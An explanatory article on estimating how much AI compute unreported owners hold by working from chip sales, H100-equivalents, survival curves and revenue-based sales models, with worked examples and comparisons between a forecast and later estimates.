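# Estimating AI compute held by actors who do not report it, from chip sales and lifespans

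## What is being counted, and who does not report

AI compute is the hardware that companies, governments and laboratories use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it consists of specialised processors that a handful of firms design and sell. Nobody publishes a full count of who has them. Some owners publish only what they spend, many publish nothing, and a few have reasons to hide their holdings. Outsiders can still estimate what such owners hold, because most chips are sold and the sales appear in some company's accounts. They start with the number of chips sold, then subtract those that have been retired and those held by known owners. The result, called the *remainder*, is an estimate of what everyone else has.

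### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An *AI chip* here means a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. The definition excludes the processors in self-driving cars. It also excludes gaming cards, although some people use them for AI work.

Much of the public data comes from one database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and now Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Other writers often reuse these figures, so two articles that agree may be relying on the same estimate.

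Counting chips one by one would mislead, since a Google TPU v7 has about fifteen times the peak speed of an H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. Epoch AI therefore converts everything into *H100-equivalents* (H100e):

capacity in H100e = sum over all chip types of (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of that type ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

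"8-bit" refers to numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common for training and running models. Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for chips that cannot work in 8 bits. The H100 is the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit measures rated speed, which real workloads may not reach.

The first quarter of 2024 shows how much difference the conversion makes. These are rounded median estimates for some of the chips sold that quarter, from the quarterly table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

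| Chip | Designer | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 551,000 | 551,000 | 1.00 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 416,000 | 83,000 | 0.20 |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia | Amazon | 250,000 | 48,000 | 0.19 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 139,000 | 21,000 | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 100,000 | 35,000 | 0.35 |
| MI300X | AMD | 34,000 | 46,000 | 1.32 |

Across everything in the database for that quarter, the H100 and H200 made up a little under a third of the chips and about 60% of the capacity. Readers should first check whether a figure counts chips or capacity, which is harder to tell when the two totals are similar, as they were in late 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts shipments by then at roughly 20 million chips, and the total in H100e is also about 20 million, because the average chip happened to be about as powerful as one H100.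 The two numbers should diverge as newer, faster chips make up more of the sales.

### Stocks, flows and the world total

A *flow* is the quantity of chips or capacity added or removed in a period. A *stock* is the quantity that exists on a given date. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a flow, so it has to be added to the previous quarter's stock before it can be usefully compared with a world total.

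Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the usual total, an estimated 20 million or so H100e sold cumulatively through the end of 2025. Cumulative sales were about 12 million at the end of June 2025 and about 16 million at the end of September, so buyers were adding roughly 4 million a quarter. An older figure of "more than 15 million", from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, still circulates, and because the market is growing so fast, a total is close to useless without a date.

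Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, and its published growth rate can be used to calculate a total for the middle of that year. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A Russian trade-press report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), specifies that the comparison covers all chips sold to date and runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the mid-2025 total of 12 million H100e by 2.6 gives about 31 million for mid-2026. Rounding in these two inputs alone means the result could be between 29 and 33 million.

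Projecting quarterly additions forward also gives a total of 31 million. Epoch AI finds that these additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or some 26% a quarter. At that rate, the 4 million added in the last quarter of 2025 would be followed by about 5 million and then 6.3 million in the next two quarters. Both estimates start from the same database, so their agreement rules out little beyond an arithmetic error.

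Cumulative sales are not the same as the current stock of chips. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which biases its total upward. It also leaves out smaller designers and starts its series in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, which biases the total downward. Old chips have only a small effect for now because sales are growing. On the figures above, buyers acquired about 19 million of the 31 million in the last twelve months.

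A delivered chip may also wait weeks or months before anyone switches it on. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 were in operation by then, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were.

### Owning, hosting and using

Three parties can each say they "have" the same chip: its owner, the host that runs the data centre where it is installed, and the user that runs programs on it. Users often work by *remote access*, which means renting the chip over a network from a cloud provider. For example, a cloud company in California might own chips installed in a Malaysian developer's data centre and rent them to a firm in Shanghai.

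Sales records mainly show who owns chips, and even ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, because joint ventures and outside investors own part of some data centres. Chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest users of AI compute, barely appear as owners.

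Within a single firm, an AI laboratory may also use much less compute than the firm owns. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses about 1.6 million H100e. Chips can also change users without being sold. In 2026 xAI, an AI developer that was by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, some 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

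Every deduction therefore has to be based on the same thing, either who owns the chips or who uses them. Microsoft owns many of the chips that OpenAI uses, so deducting both Microsoft's holdings and OpenAI's usage would subtract those chips twice and make the remainder too small.

A company that owns no chips can still rent a great deal of compute remotely, and even an exact count of who owns chips would not show this.

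Epoch AI's ownership figures do not cover where chips are located, and American companies often build data centers abroad, so location requires separate data. Using customs records and domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Who does not report

A *non-reporting actor* is an owner or user of AI chips that publishes no usable count of them, whether or not it is hiding anything. The term covers four different groups.

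The largest holders of AI compute disclose their spending but not their chips. Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers" (the large cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. Their accounts give capital expenditure, which also covers buildings, power supply and networks. Even a figure for chips alone would not determine how much compute they bought, because some chips provide more compute per dollar than others. At the prices in Epoch AI's quarterly table, a billion dollars in early 2024 bought about 40,000 H100e as Nvidia H100s or about 73,000 H100e as Google TPU v5e chips.

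These firms count as non-reporting even though they are the "known owners" in the subtraction, because what is known about them is mostly estimated by outsiders. Google publishes no TPU volumes, and the 5 million H100e attributed to it come from a model. Any error in that model carries over into the remainder.

There are far more private firms that disclose nothing. They include many of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud providers specialising in AI, which number at least several dozen) and businesses that buy their own chips for privacy or control. AI developers can disclose just as little. Epoch AI describes OpenAI as the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI reported that capacity as electrical power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. One of the better clues to Anthropic's capacity is an internal memo from its rival OpenAI, which put it at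 1.4 gigawatts.

The resulting estimates show what a disclosure is worth. Epoch AI gives each developer a *90% interval*, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value:

- For OpenAI it runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so the top is 1.75 times the bottom.
- For Anthropic the range is 0.84 to 1.72 million, a factor of two.
- For xAI, now listed as SpaceXAI, it is only 551,000 to 700,000, a factor of 1.3.

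xAI's interval is the narrowest although OpenAI is the company that disclosed its capacity. Most of xAI's chips stood in two large and well-studied data centres, which seems to have helped the estimators more than a company-wide figure in gigawatts did.

Government and military holdings are harder to identify. Epoch AI names American national laboratories among the owners that it does not list separately, but it has no category for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Nvidia reports that around 15% of its AI sales in 2025 were for "sovereign AI", its term for investment that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. That share is a poor guide to state holdings because companies appear to own most of the hardware in these projects. A military that rents from a commercial cloud would not be counted as an owner.

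The fourth group consists of buyers who obtained chips in violation of export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, under rules that it has tightened and loosened several times. The H100's performance is almost ten times the current threshold, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total usually includes these chips because Nvidia recorded their sale before they were diverted, but a calculation based on sales assigns them to the wrong owner.

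Another approach is to count data centres directly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also draws on Epoch AI's work, does this for more than 500 systems, but it relies on public data and can easily miss an owner that publishes nothing. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large clusters and treated the Chinese part as a lower bound because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres still covers only a minority of the estimated world stock. Lists of sites therefore give a lower bound, whereas an estimate that starts from sales includes chips whether or not their owners report them.

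### Why forecasters and governments want the number

The stock of chips matters to forecasters because it limits how much AI training and everyday use the world can support at once. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

The total also limits how long the leading developers can grow faster than everyone else. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the world does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow little faster than chip production. How soon this happens depends on how much compute others hold, which nobody reports.

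Governments have more immediate uses for it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that export controls are only as good as the understanding of what the controlled chips make possible. A government deciding whether to tighten the rules on a chip or restrict cloud rentals needs some idea of what the other side already has. Several governments also impose duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a regulator who does not know where the large holdings are may not know whom to ask.

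An international agreement to limit AI training or AI hardware would need the most accurate estimates. Each party would declare its chips, and the others would want an independent estimate to check the declaration against. The world total is so large that even a small percentage error could hide an undeclared developer. An error of 5% could be excellent by the standards of market research, but in a stock of 20 million H100e it is 1 million H100e, which is more than xAI's entire estimated use at the end of 2025.

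## The calculation that turns sales into a stock

To get from sales to a stock, an estimator takes the sales of each past year, multiplies them by the share of those chips still in service, and adds up the results:

K(t) = sum over all years v up to t of S(v) × p(t − v)

K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, in H100e, and S(v) is the capacity sold in year v. The survival curve p gives the share of chips still in service at each age. Chips sold in year v are t − v years old at the end of year t, so p(t − v) is the share of them still in service. Estimators usually set p(0) to 1, which assumes that no chip leaves service in the year it is sold.

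This form assumes that p depends only on age, but owners may keep old chips longer during a shortage, and one designer's chips may outlast another's. Anyone with good enough data can use a separate curve for each chip type. It is also safer to apply the curve to chip counts and convert to H100e afterwards, because the weakest chips in a cohort probably leave service first. When 80% of the chips remain, they could still provide 90% of the original capacity.

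### The running form, and the terms for one country or owner

The same stock can also come from a yearly update:

K(t) = K(t − 1) + S(t) − R(t)

R(t) is retirements, the capacity that was in service at the end of last year but not at the end of this one. Each earlier cohort contributes S(v) × [p(t − 1 − v) − p(t − v)] to R(t). The two forms agree exactly if K(t − 1) includes every older chip still running. The running form is convenient when someone has published a stock for some date, because the estimator can start from that figure and ignore older sales. Any error in the published stock carries forward into later estimates.

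For the world as a whole, chips enter through sales and leave through retirement. A single country has more ways in and out:

K_c(t) = K_c(t − 1) + D(t) + M(t) − X(t) − R(t)

K_c is the stock located in the country, and R now covers only retirements there. D is domestic production, M is imports and X is exports, including chips that pass through on their way elsewhere. M has to include smuggled chips, although customs records do not. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate for China has similar components (legal purchases from abroad, smuggled chips and domestic production) but also includes chips that Chinese users access remotely. K_c excludes remote access because a chip in Malaysia is part of Malaysia's stock, whoever rents it. Remote access belongs in a separate count of use.

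A single owner's stock grows when it acquires new or second-hand chips and shrinks when it retires or resells them. When a cloud company sells old processors, they leave its holdings but still belong in the world total. An estimator who mistakenly records them as retired removes them from that total, and therefore from the remainder attributed to non-reporting actors, even though one of those actors may be running them.

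### A worked example

Suppose that designers sell 1, 2, 5 and 10 million H100e in four successive years, and that 95% of a cohort survives to age one, 85% to age two and 60% to age three. These numbers are invented. At the end of the fourth year the stock looks like this:

| Year of sale | Sold (million H100e) | Share surviving | Still in service (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
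| 2 | 2 | 85% | 1.70 |
| 3 | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | 10.00 |
| Total | 18 | | 17.05 |

The running form gives year-end stocks of 1, 2.95, 7.75 and 17.05 million, with retirements of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7 million in the last three years.

About 40% of the oldest chips have been retired, but the stock is only 5% below cumulative sales because the oldest cohort was small. If 30% of that cohort had survived instead of 60%, the total would fall by another 0.3 million, or less than 2%. A 10% error in the last year's sales would change the total by 1 million, more than all retirements combined. While sales grow this fast, a better figure for recent sales improves the estimate more than a better survival curve does.

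That ranking depends on sales growth. If the same 18 million had been sold evenly, at 4.5 million a year, the same curve would leave 15.3 million in service, and ignoring retirements would overstate the stock by almost 18%.

The formula can put a limit on what all owners hold together, but dividing that total among them takes separate evidence, starting with what the known owners hold. Suppose company A holds 9 million H100e, company B holds 3 million and everybody else holds 5.05 million, for a world total of 17.05 million. If A sells 1 million to B without telling anyone, A's holding falls to 8 million and B's rises by a third to 4 million, but the world total, the sales figures and the survival curve stay the same. An outsider who knew the world total exactly would still put B at 3 million, a quarter below its true holding.

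### Where the method comes from

National statisticians use this calculation to estimate a country's stock of buildings, vehicles and machines, and call it the *perpetual inventory method*. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statistical offices, calls it the most widely used approach to measuring fixed assets. The manual defines a stock as the sum of past investment, corrected for retirement and loss of efficiency.

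Dey-Chowdhury, in *Perpetual inventory method*, explains that Britain's statistics office has to choose a service life for each kind of asset, a retirement distribution (how widely retirements scatter around that life) and a depreciation function (how quickly the asset loses value). The first two determine the survival curve. Statisticians need the depreciation function only for the *net* capital stock, which values assets after wear and ageing. The *gross* stock counts whatever is still in service as if it were new.

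A total in H100e is a gross stock. An A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, counts for about 0.32 H100e for as long as it runs, even if its owner has written its value down to zero. This seems right for a measure of rated speed, since an ageing chip keeps performing its operations until it fails. But it means an estimator cannot simply use a company's depreciation schedule as the survival curve. Counting in operations per second also avoids the price adjustments that national accountants have to make before they can add up decades of spending.

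Researchers who study electronic waste run the same calculation to find what comes out. Their "sales-lifespan" models, which the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* uses, estimate how many old fridges or laptops households and firms will discard in a year:

discards in year t = sum over earlier years v of S(v) × share of the cohort discarded at age t − v

This is R(t) under another name. The modellers usually take the shares from a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with one parameter for the typical life and another for how tightly discards cluster around it. Its survival curve is

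p(a) = exp(−(a / b)^k)

where a is age, b sets the time scale and k the shape. With b at five years and k at 2, it leaves 96% of a cohort after one year, 85% after two and 70% after three. With k above 1 the risk of discard rises with age, which is plausible for equipment that becomes obsolete. The modellers avoid a separate starting stock by extending their sales series far enough back that hardly anything older could still be in use. One of their habits does not carry over to AI chips. A laptop's "lifespan" in these models includes the years it spends in a drawer before somebody throws it out, whereas a chip that sits in a warehouse does no computing.

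The closest precedent is Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's 2011 study, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007 and estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, with growth of 58% a year. They multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the performance of a typical one, much as Epoch AI does with H100e. Counts of installed machines already include the old ones, so where they could find such counts, they needed neither a lifespan nor a starting stock. Where they had only shipments, they had to assume how many years a device stays in use and add up the shipments of those years. That amounts to a survival curve that stays at 100% and then drops to zero. Nobody publishes a count of installed AI chips, so estimators today nearly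 always have to work from shipments and an assumed lifespan.

### The chips sold before the records begin

The formula uses sales from every past year, but sales records only go back to a certain date. The chips already in service on that date are the *starting stock*, and the analyst has to guess how many there were.

Economists have a standard shortcut. If investment had been growing by a fraction g every year before the records start, and a fraction d of the stock left service each year, then

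starting stock = first recorded year's investment ÷ (g + d)

The first recorded year for AI chips is 2022. Epoch AI's quarterly table adds up to about 0.28 million H100e for that year, though it leaves out January for Nvidia and the first ten months for Google. If sales had doubled every year until then (g = 1) and no chip had been retired (d = 0), chips sold before 2022 would add another 0.28 million. If sales had grown by 50% a year instead, those older chips would add about 0.57 million.

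*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes a much larger stock, roughly 2 million H100e before 2023. For that total to fit the recorded 2022 sales, sales in the years up to 2022 would have to have grown by only about 16% a year. Some of the gap must come from the missing months and from designers that the table does not cover that early. Even so, the two estimates of the stock at the end of 2022 may differ by a factor of two or more, and there is little data to show which is closer.

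Fast growth makes this less of a problem. If the stock grows by a factor G each year and no chip is ever retired, the share older than n years is 1 ÷ G^n. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts G at 3.3 since 2022. At that rate, less than 1% of the stock is more than four years old. At the slower rate of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, the share is about 2%. It would be 16% for the computers that Hilbert and López studied. A stock of buildings growing at 3% a year would have 89% of its value in buildings more than four years old, so national accountants work hard to find old investment figures.

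Epoch AI uses this argument to justify starting its series so late, saying that the last two years of shipments would dominate the stock even if chips lasted forever. Its sales figures support this. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, buyers had acquired only about 1.6 million before 2024. Retirement makes the missing early sales matter even less. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that a typical Nvidia chip lasts between three and six years and acknowledges that some chips from 2022 may already be out of use.

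Dean's starting stock of 2 million H100e is half of his total at the end of 2023. Even if all those chips kept running, they would be only 11% of the total at the end of 2025 and 2% at the end of 2027. An error of 1 million H100e in the starting stock would therefore change the 2023 estimate by about 25%, but the 2027 estimate by at most about 1%.

This reassurance applies only to the world total and to owners who keep buying. For example, a laboratory might have bought 20,000 A100s in 2021 and been legally unable to buy more after the export controls of October 2022. An estimate of its holding may depend almost entirely on the starting stock and the survival curve, however many newer chips American cloud companies have bought. Some of the non-reporting actors that matter most to governments are in a similar position.

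### Running the calculation forward

A forecaster can extend the formula into the future by replacing recorded sales with predicted ones, but the result then depends heavily on the starting date. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cited Epoch AI for about 20 million AI chips "today", doubling roughly every nine months to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Doubling from August 2026 gives around 170 million, close to that figure. But Epoch AI's count of about 20 million describes late 2025, and the same doubling from the end of that year gives 320 million.

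Dean's more detailed forecast supplies the hardware figures for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100e at the time and projected 100 million by the end of 2027.

The projection multiplies two growth rates. Dean expects chips to deliver 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon area each year, in line with the historical trend, and expects manufacturers to make 1.65 times as much AI chip area. The product is growth of about 2.2 times a year. Advanced packaging (which joins processor and memory) and high-bandwidth memory limit how much chip area manufacturers can make. Dean projects that capacity for each will double every year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

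The table compares the forecast with later estimates, all in millions of H100e. The Epoch AI figures for 2022 and 2023 are sums of its quarterly medians. The cumulative figure for 2024 follows from Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025, and the sales figures for 2024 and 2025 are differences between the cumulative figures.

| Year | Dean: produced | Dean: stock at year end | Epoch AI: sold | Epoch AI: cumulative sales |
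|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | about 5 | about 6.7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | about 13 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | – | about 31 by mid-year |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | – | – |

The running form shows how much compute Dean retires each year. The 4 million H100e in stock at the end of 2023 plus the 5 million produced in 2024 make 9 million, but the table has 8.5 million, so half a million must have left service during 2024. By the same subtraction, 1.5 million leave in 2025, 3 million in 2026 and none in 2027. This pattern is odd for chips that Dean takes to be usable for roughly four years, though rounding probably explains most of it. The total for the end of 2027 fits that lifespan better. A strict four-year life would remove the 4 million H100e that existed at the end of 2023 and leave 101 million.

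Comparing the two sets of figures requires checking that they count the same chips. Dean measures *total processing performance*, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For most chips, this gives the same ratio to an H100 as the 8-bit speeds that Epoch AI uses. Dean counts only chips that score at least 4,000 on this scale and meet a minimum performance per unit of chip area. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the A100 just qualifies.

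Several chips in Epoch AI's database fall below the floor of a quarter of an H100, mainly Google's TPU v5e, Amazon's first Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Nvidia's H20. Together they make up roughly 750,000 H100e, about 11% of cumulative sales through 2024. Their share fell quickly afterwards as Google and Amazon moved to more powerful chips. The floor may not have removed them from Dean's totals in practice, because Dean derives the 2023 figure from Nvidia's shipments and estimated market share.

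The two counts differ most for 2023, when Dean has 2 million H100e produced and Epoch AI has 1.3 million sold. The floor cannot explain this gap, because it would make Dean's count the smaller one. They nearly agree on Nvidia, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million. Most of the difference comes from other companies' chips, which Dean puts at 0.8 million, mostly Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI at just under 0.2 million, all Google's. Epoch AI's figures for that year leave out Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but those companies probably sold too little to account for the gap.

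The two stock columns are not directly comparable either. Dean's includes 2 million H100e from before 2023 and subtracts retirements, while Epoch AI's begins in 2022 and subtracts nothing. By the end of 2025, Dean's retirements equalled the starting stock, so the 18 million also equals total production from 2023 through 2025. Epoch AI's sales figure for the same three years is about 19.7 million. Dean's forecast was therefore about 9% too low, which is close for a market growing this fast.

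Two errors partly offset each other in that result. Dean seems to have set the 2023 figure too high and growth in 2025 too low. The forecast was for production to rise 2.2 times that year, but Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute rose 2.7 times.

The gap has probably widened since. A steady path between Dean's figures for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 gives about 27 million H100e in mid-2026, compared with roughly 31 million in cumulative sales. If quarterly additions kept growing by 26%, cumulative sales would reach about 49 million at the end of 2026 and pass 100 million in the last quarter of 2027, a little ahead of Dean's date. Most of that 100 million would come from chips not yet made when Epoch AI last updated its data, so the projection depends far more on future production than on what is known about chips already in service.

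## Estimating how many AI chips were sold

Recent sales affect the estimated stock more than any other input, but few designers publish sales figures. Of the six that Epoch AI covers, only Cambricon reports how many chips it sells each year. For the others, estimators infer sales from revenue, production costs, isolated company statements or analysts' opinions. The world total combines these estimates, although the evidence is much better for some designers than for others.

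### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the capacity in the database, so its estimate matters most. The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides money by price. For each quarter and each type of chip:

chips sold = compute revenue × share earned from hardware × share earned from that chip ÷ average price

Epoch AI then converts the count into H100e.

The first term comes from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue and divides it into "compute" (mostly processors and servers) and "networking" (the cables and switches that connect them). Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is mostly calendar 2024.

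| Fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| 2026, first three quarters | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Epoch AI found no explicit split for 2022, so for that year of the series it assumed that compute was 75% of the total. Compute revenue also includes software and cloud services, worth about $2 billion in 2024, so the model uses an assumed hardware share of 95 to 99%.

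Dividing the revenue among chip types takes more judgement because Nvidia gives no regular breakdown. Its executives do often comment on the split when they present results. They reported $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, in the quarter ending January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI estimates from such remarks that the H100 and H200 (together called Hopper) earned about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. Versions weakened for China earned around 15% while Nvidia could legally export them.

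The model makes simplifying assumptions where there is no information. It gives the L40, a lesser data-centre chip, a share of zero, so it counts any L40 revenue as extra H100s. It also treats the H100 and H200 as one product. This doesn't change the total in H100e, but Epoch AI notes that the H200 has 76% more memory, so the mix matters for estimates of memory.

Prices come from press reports and analysts. The table gives the model's range for the main chips, with the geometric mean as the middle value.

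| Chip | Price range | Middle | H100e per chip | Middle price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 0.32 | $39,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 | 1.00 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 | 1.00 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 1.00 | $25,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 0.15 | $82,000 |
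| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 2.53 | $14,700 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 2.53 | $17,100 |

The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. A server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips alone, according to one estimate. If Nvidia sold all its chips this way, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would greatly overestimate the number sold. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, seem to assemble most of the servers, and Nvidia's own servers made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue, according to a 2023 article. Epoch AI widened its price ranges instead of modelling the server market separately.

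The quarter ending 26 January 2025 makes a convenient example, because Nvidia itself gave the Blackwell revenue:

$11 billion ÷ $37,200 per chip ≈ 296,000 chips

296,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 750,000 H100e

At the ends of the price range, the same revenue corresponds to 262,000 or 333,000 chips. The last step is to assign sales to calendar quarters, for which Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. Since 65 of the 91 days in this fiscal quarter fell in 2024, about 211,000 of the chips are assigned to the fourth quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly table lists 201,000, partly because the full model also deducts software revenue.

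If the assumed price is 10% too high in every quarter, every count is 9% too low, and adding up more quarters does not cancel the error. For Nvidia's share of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025, the undercount would be more than 1 million H100e. A wrong split between chips also skews the estimate, because at 2025 prices a billion dollars buys about 39,000 H100e as Hopper chips or 68,000 as B200s.

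### The test against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped through October, excluding China. This let Epoch AI compare its model with Nvidia's own figure.

| Through October 2025, excluding China | Model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
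| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The total number of chips agrees well because the undercount of Blackwell chips and the overcount of Hopper chips offset each other. They offset less in H100e, because each Blackwell chip counts for two and a half times as much as a Hopper chip.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but small print on the slide indicated that Nvidia counted each die (a separate piece of silicon) as a GPU. A Blackwell package contains two dies, so the figure equals 3 million chips in the usual sense. Anyone who missed the small print would overcount by 3 million chips, or 7.6 million H100e, which is more than a third of everything sold through 2025. Rounding does not explain the gap between 3 million and the model's 2.54 million chips. The model's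 chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million.

Some of the revenue that the model assigns to Hopper may have come from Blackwell. Cutting Hopper to 4 million chips would free about $9 billion, enough for another 220,000 Blackwell chips at the model's average price of roughly $39,000. That would close about half of the gap. To close the rest, the average Blackwell price would have to be about 8% lower, or about $36,000. A lower price is plausible because the model prices every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, which includes an Nvidia central processor, and chips sold without one cost slightly less. The model also counts the weaker B100 as a B200. If Nvidia sold many B100s, the true capacity is somewhat below 11.6 million H100e.

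The model's Hopper revenue does not quite match Huang's figure either. He said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but the model assigns them about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, which is hard to reconcile with the stated 4 million. Epoch AI therefore leans towards an average price nearer $30,000. Servers, software and L40s could account for some of the extra $26 billion, though the L40 probably explains little of it, since one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

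The match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's figure to adjust the model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that made chip prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing it would have pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, and the count hardly changed. They did not adjust the model to close the 15% gap for Blackwell, so that gap is probably a better guide to how far off such a model can be when there is no disclosure to correct it.

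Huang's count also covers a shrinking share of the total. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $227 billion for the three quarters after October 2025, nearly 75% as much as in the previous 45 months. Its revenue slides now divide the data-centre total by type of customer and don't list compute separately. Anyone using only those slides must therefore assume the compute share, which ranged from 82% to 89% in the three most recent periods above.

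### Google and AMD

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so its spending on them can be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its fiscal 2024. Its executives have said that 65 to 70% of this kind of revenue comes from custom processors and the rest from networking chips, which puts processors at $8 to 8.5 billion. Epoch AI subtracts about $1 billion for Meta, whose spending is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. The corresponding figure for 2025 is about $12 billion.

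This subtraction may miss a customer, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2025 Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, believed that Broadcom's existing customers for custom processors were Google, Meta and ByteDance. Anything that ByteDance bought in 2024 would appear in Epoch AI's estimate as TPUs.

Neither company publishes a price per TPU. Epoch AI estimates what each one costs to make, by adding up the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging and the assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

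price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At margins of 50% to 65%, Google would pay $9,800 to $14,700 per chip, with a median of $12,000. Two outside estimates of the price, $12,000 and $13,000, are close to this median. A third is $8,000, and at that price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips than at the median.

The mix of TPU versions matters even more. Epoch AI estimates it from product announcements and conversations with experts, since Google and the press reveal little. In January 2026 it revised the mix and Broadcom's margins after expert feedback, mainly by assuming that Google switches to new versions faster. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but raised their capacity by 36%, even though the revenue had barely changed. A similar shift occurred in the third quarter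 of 2026, when Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65% in units, to roughly 800,000, and doubled in H100e.

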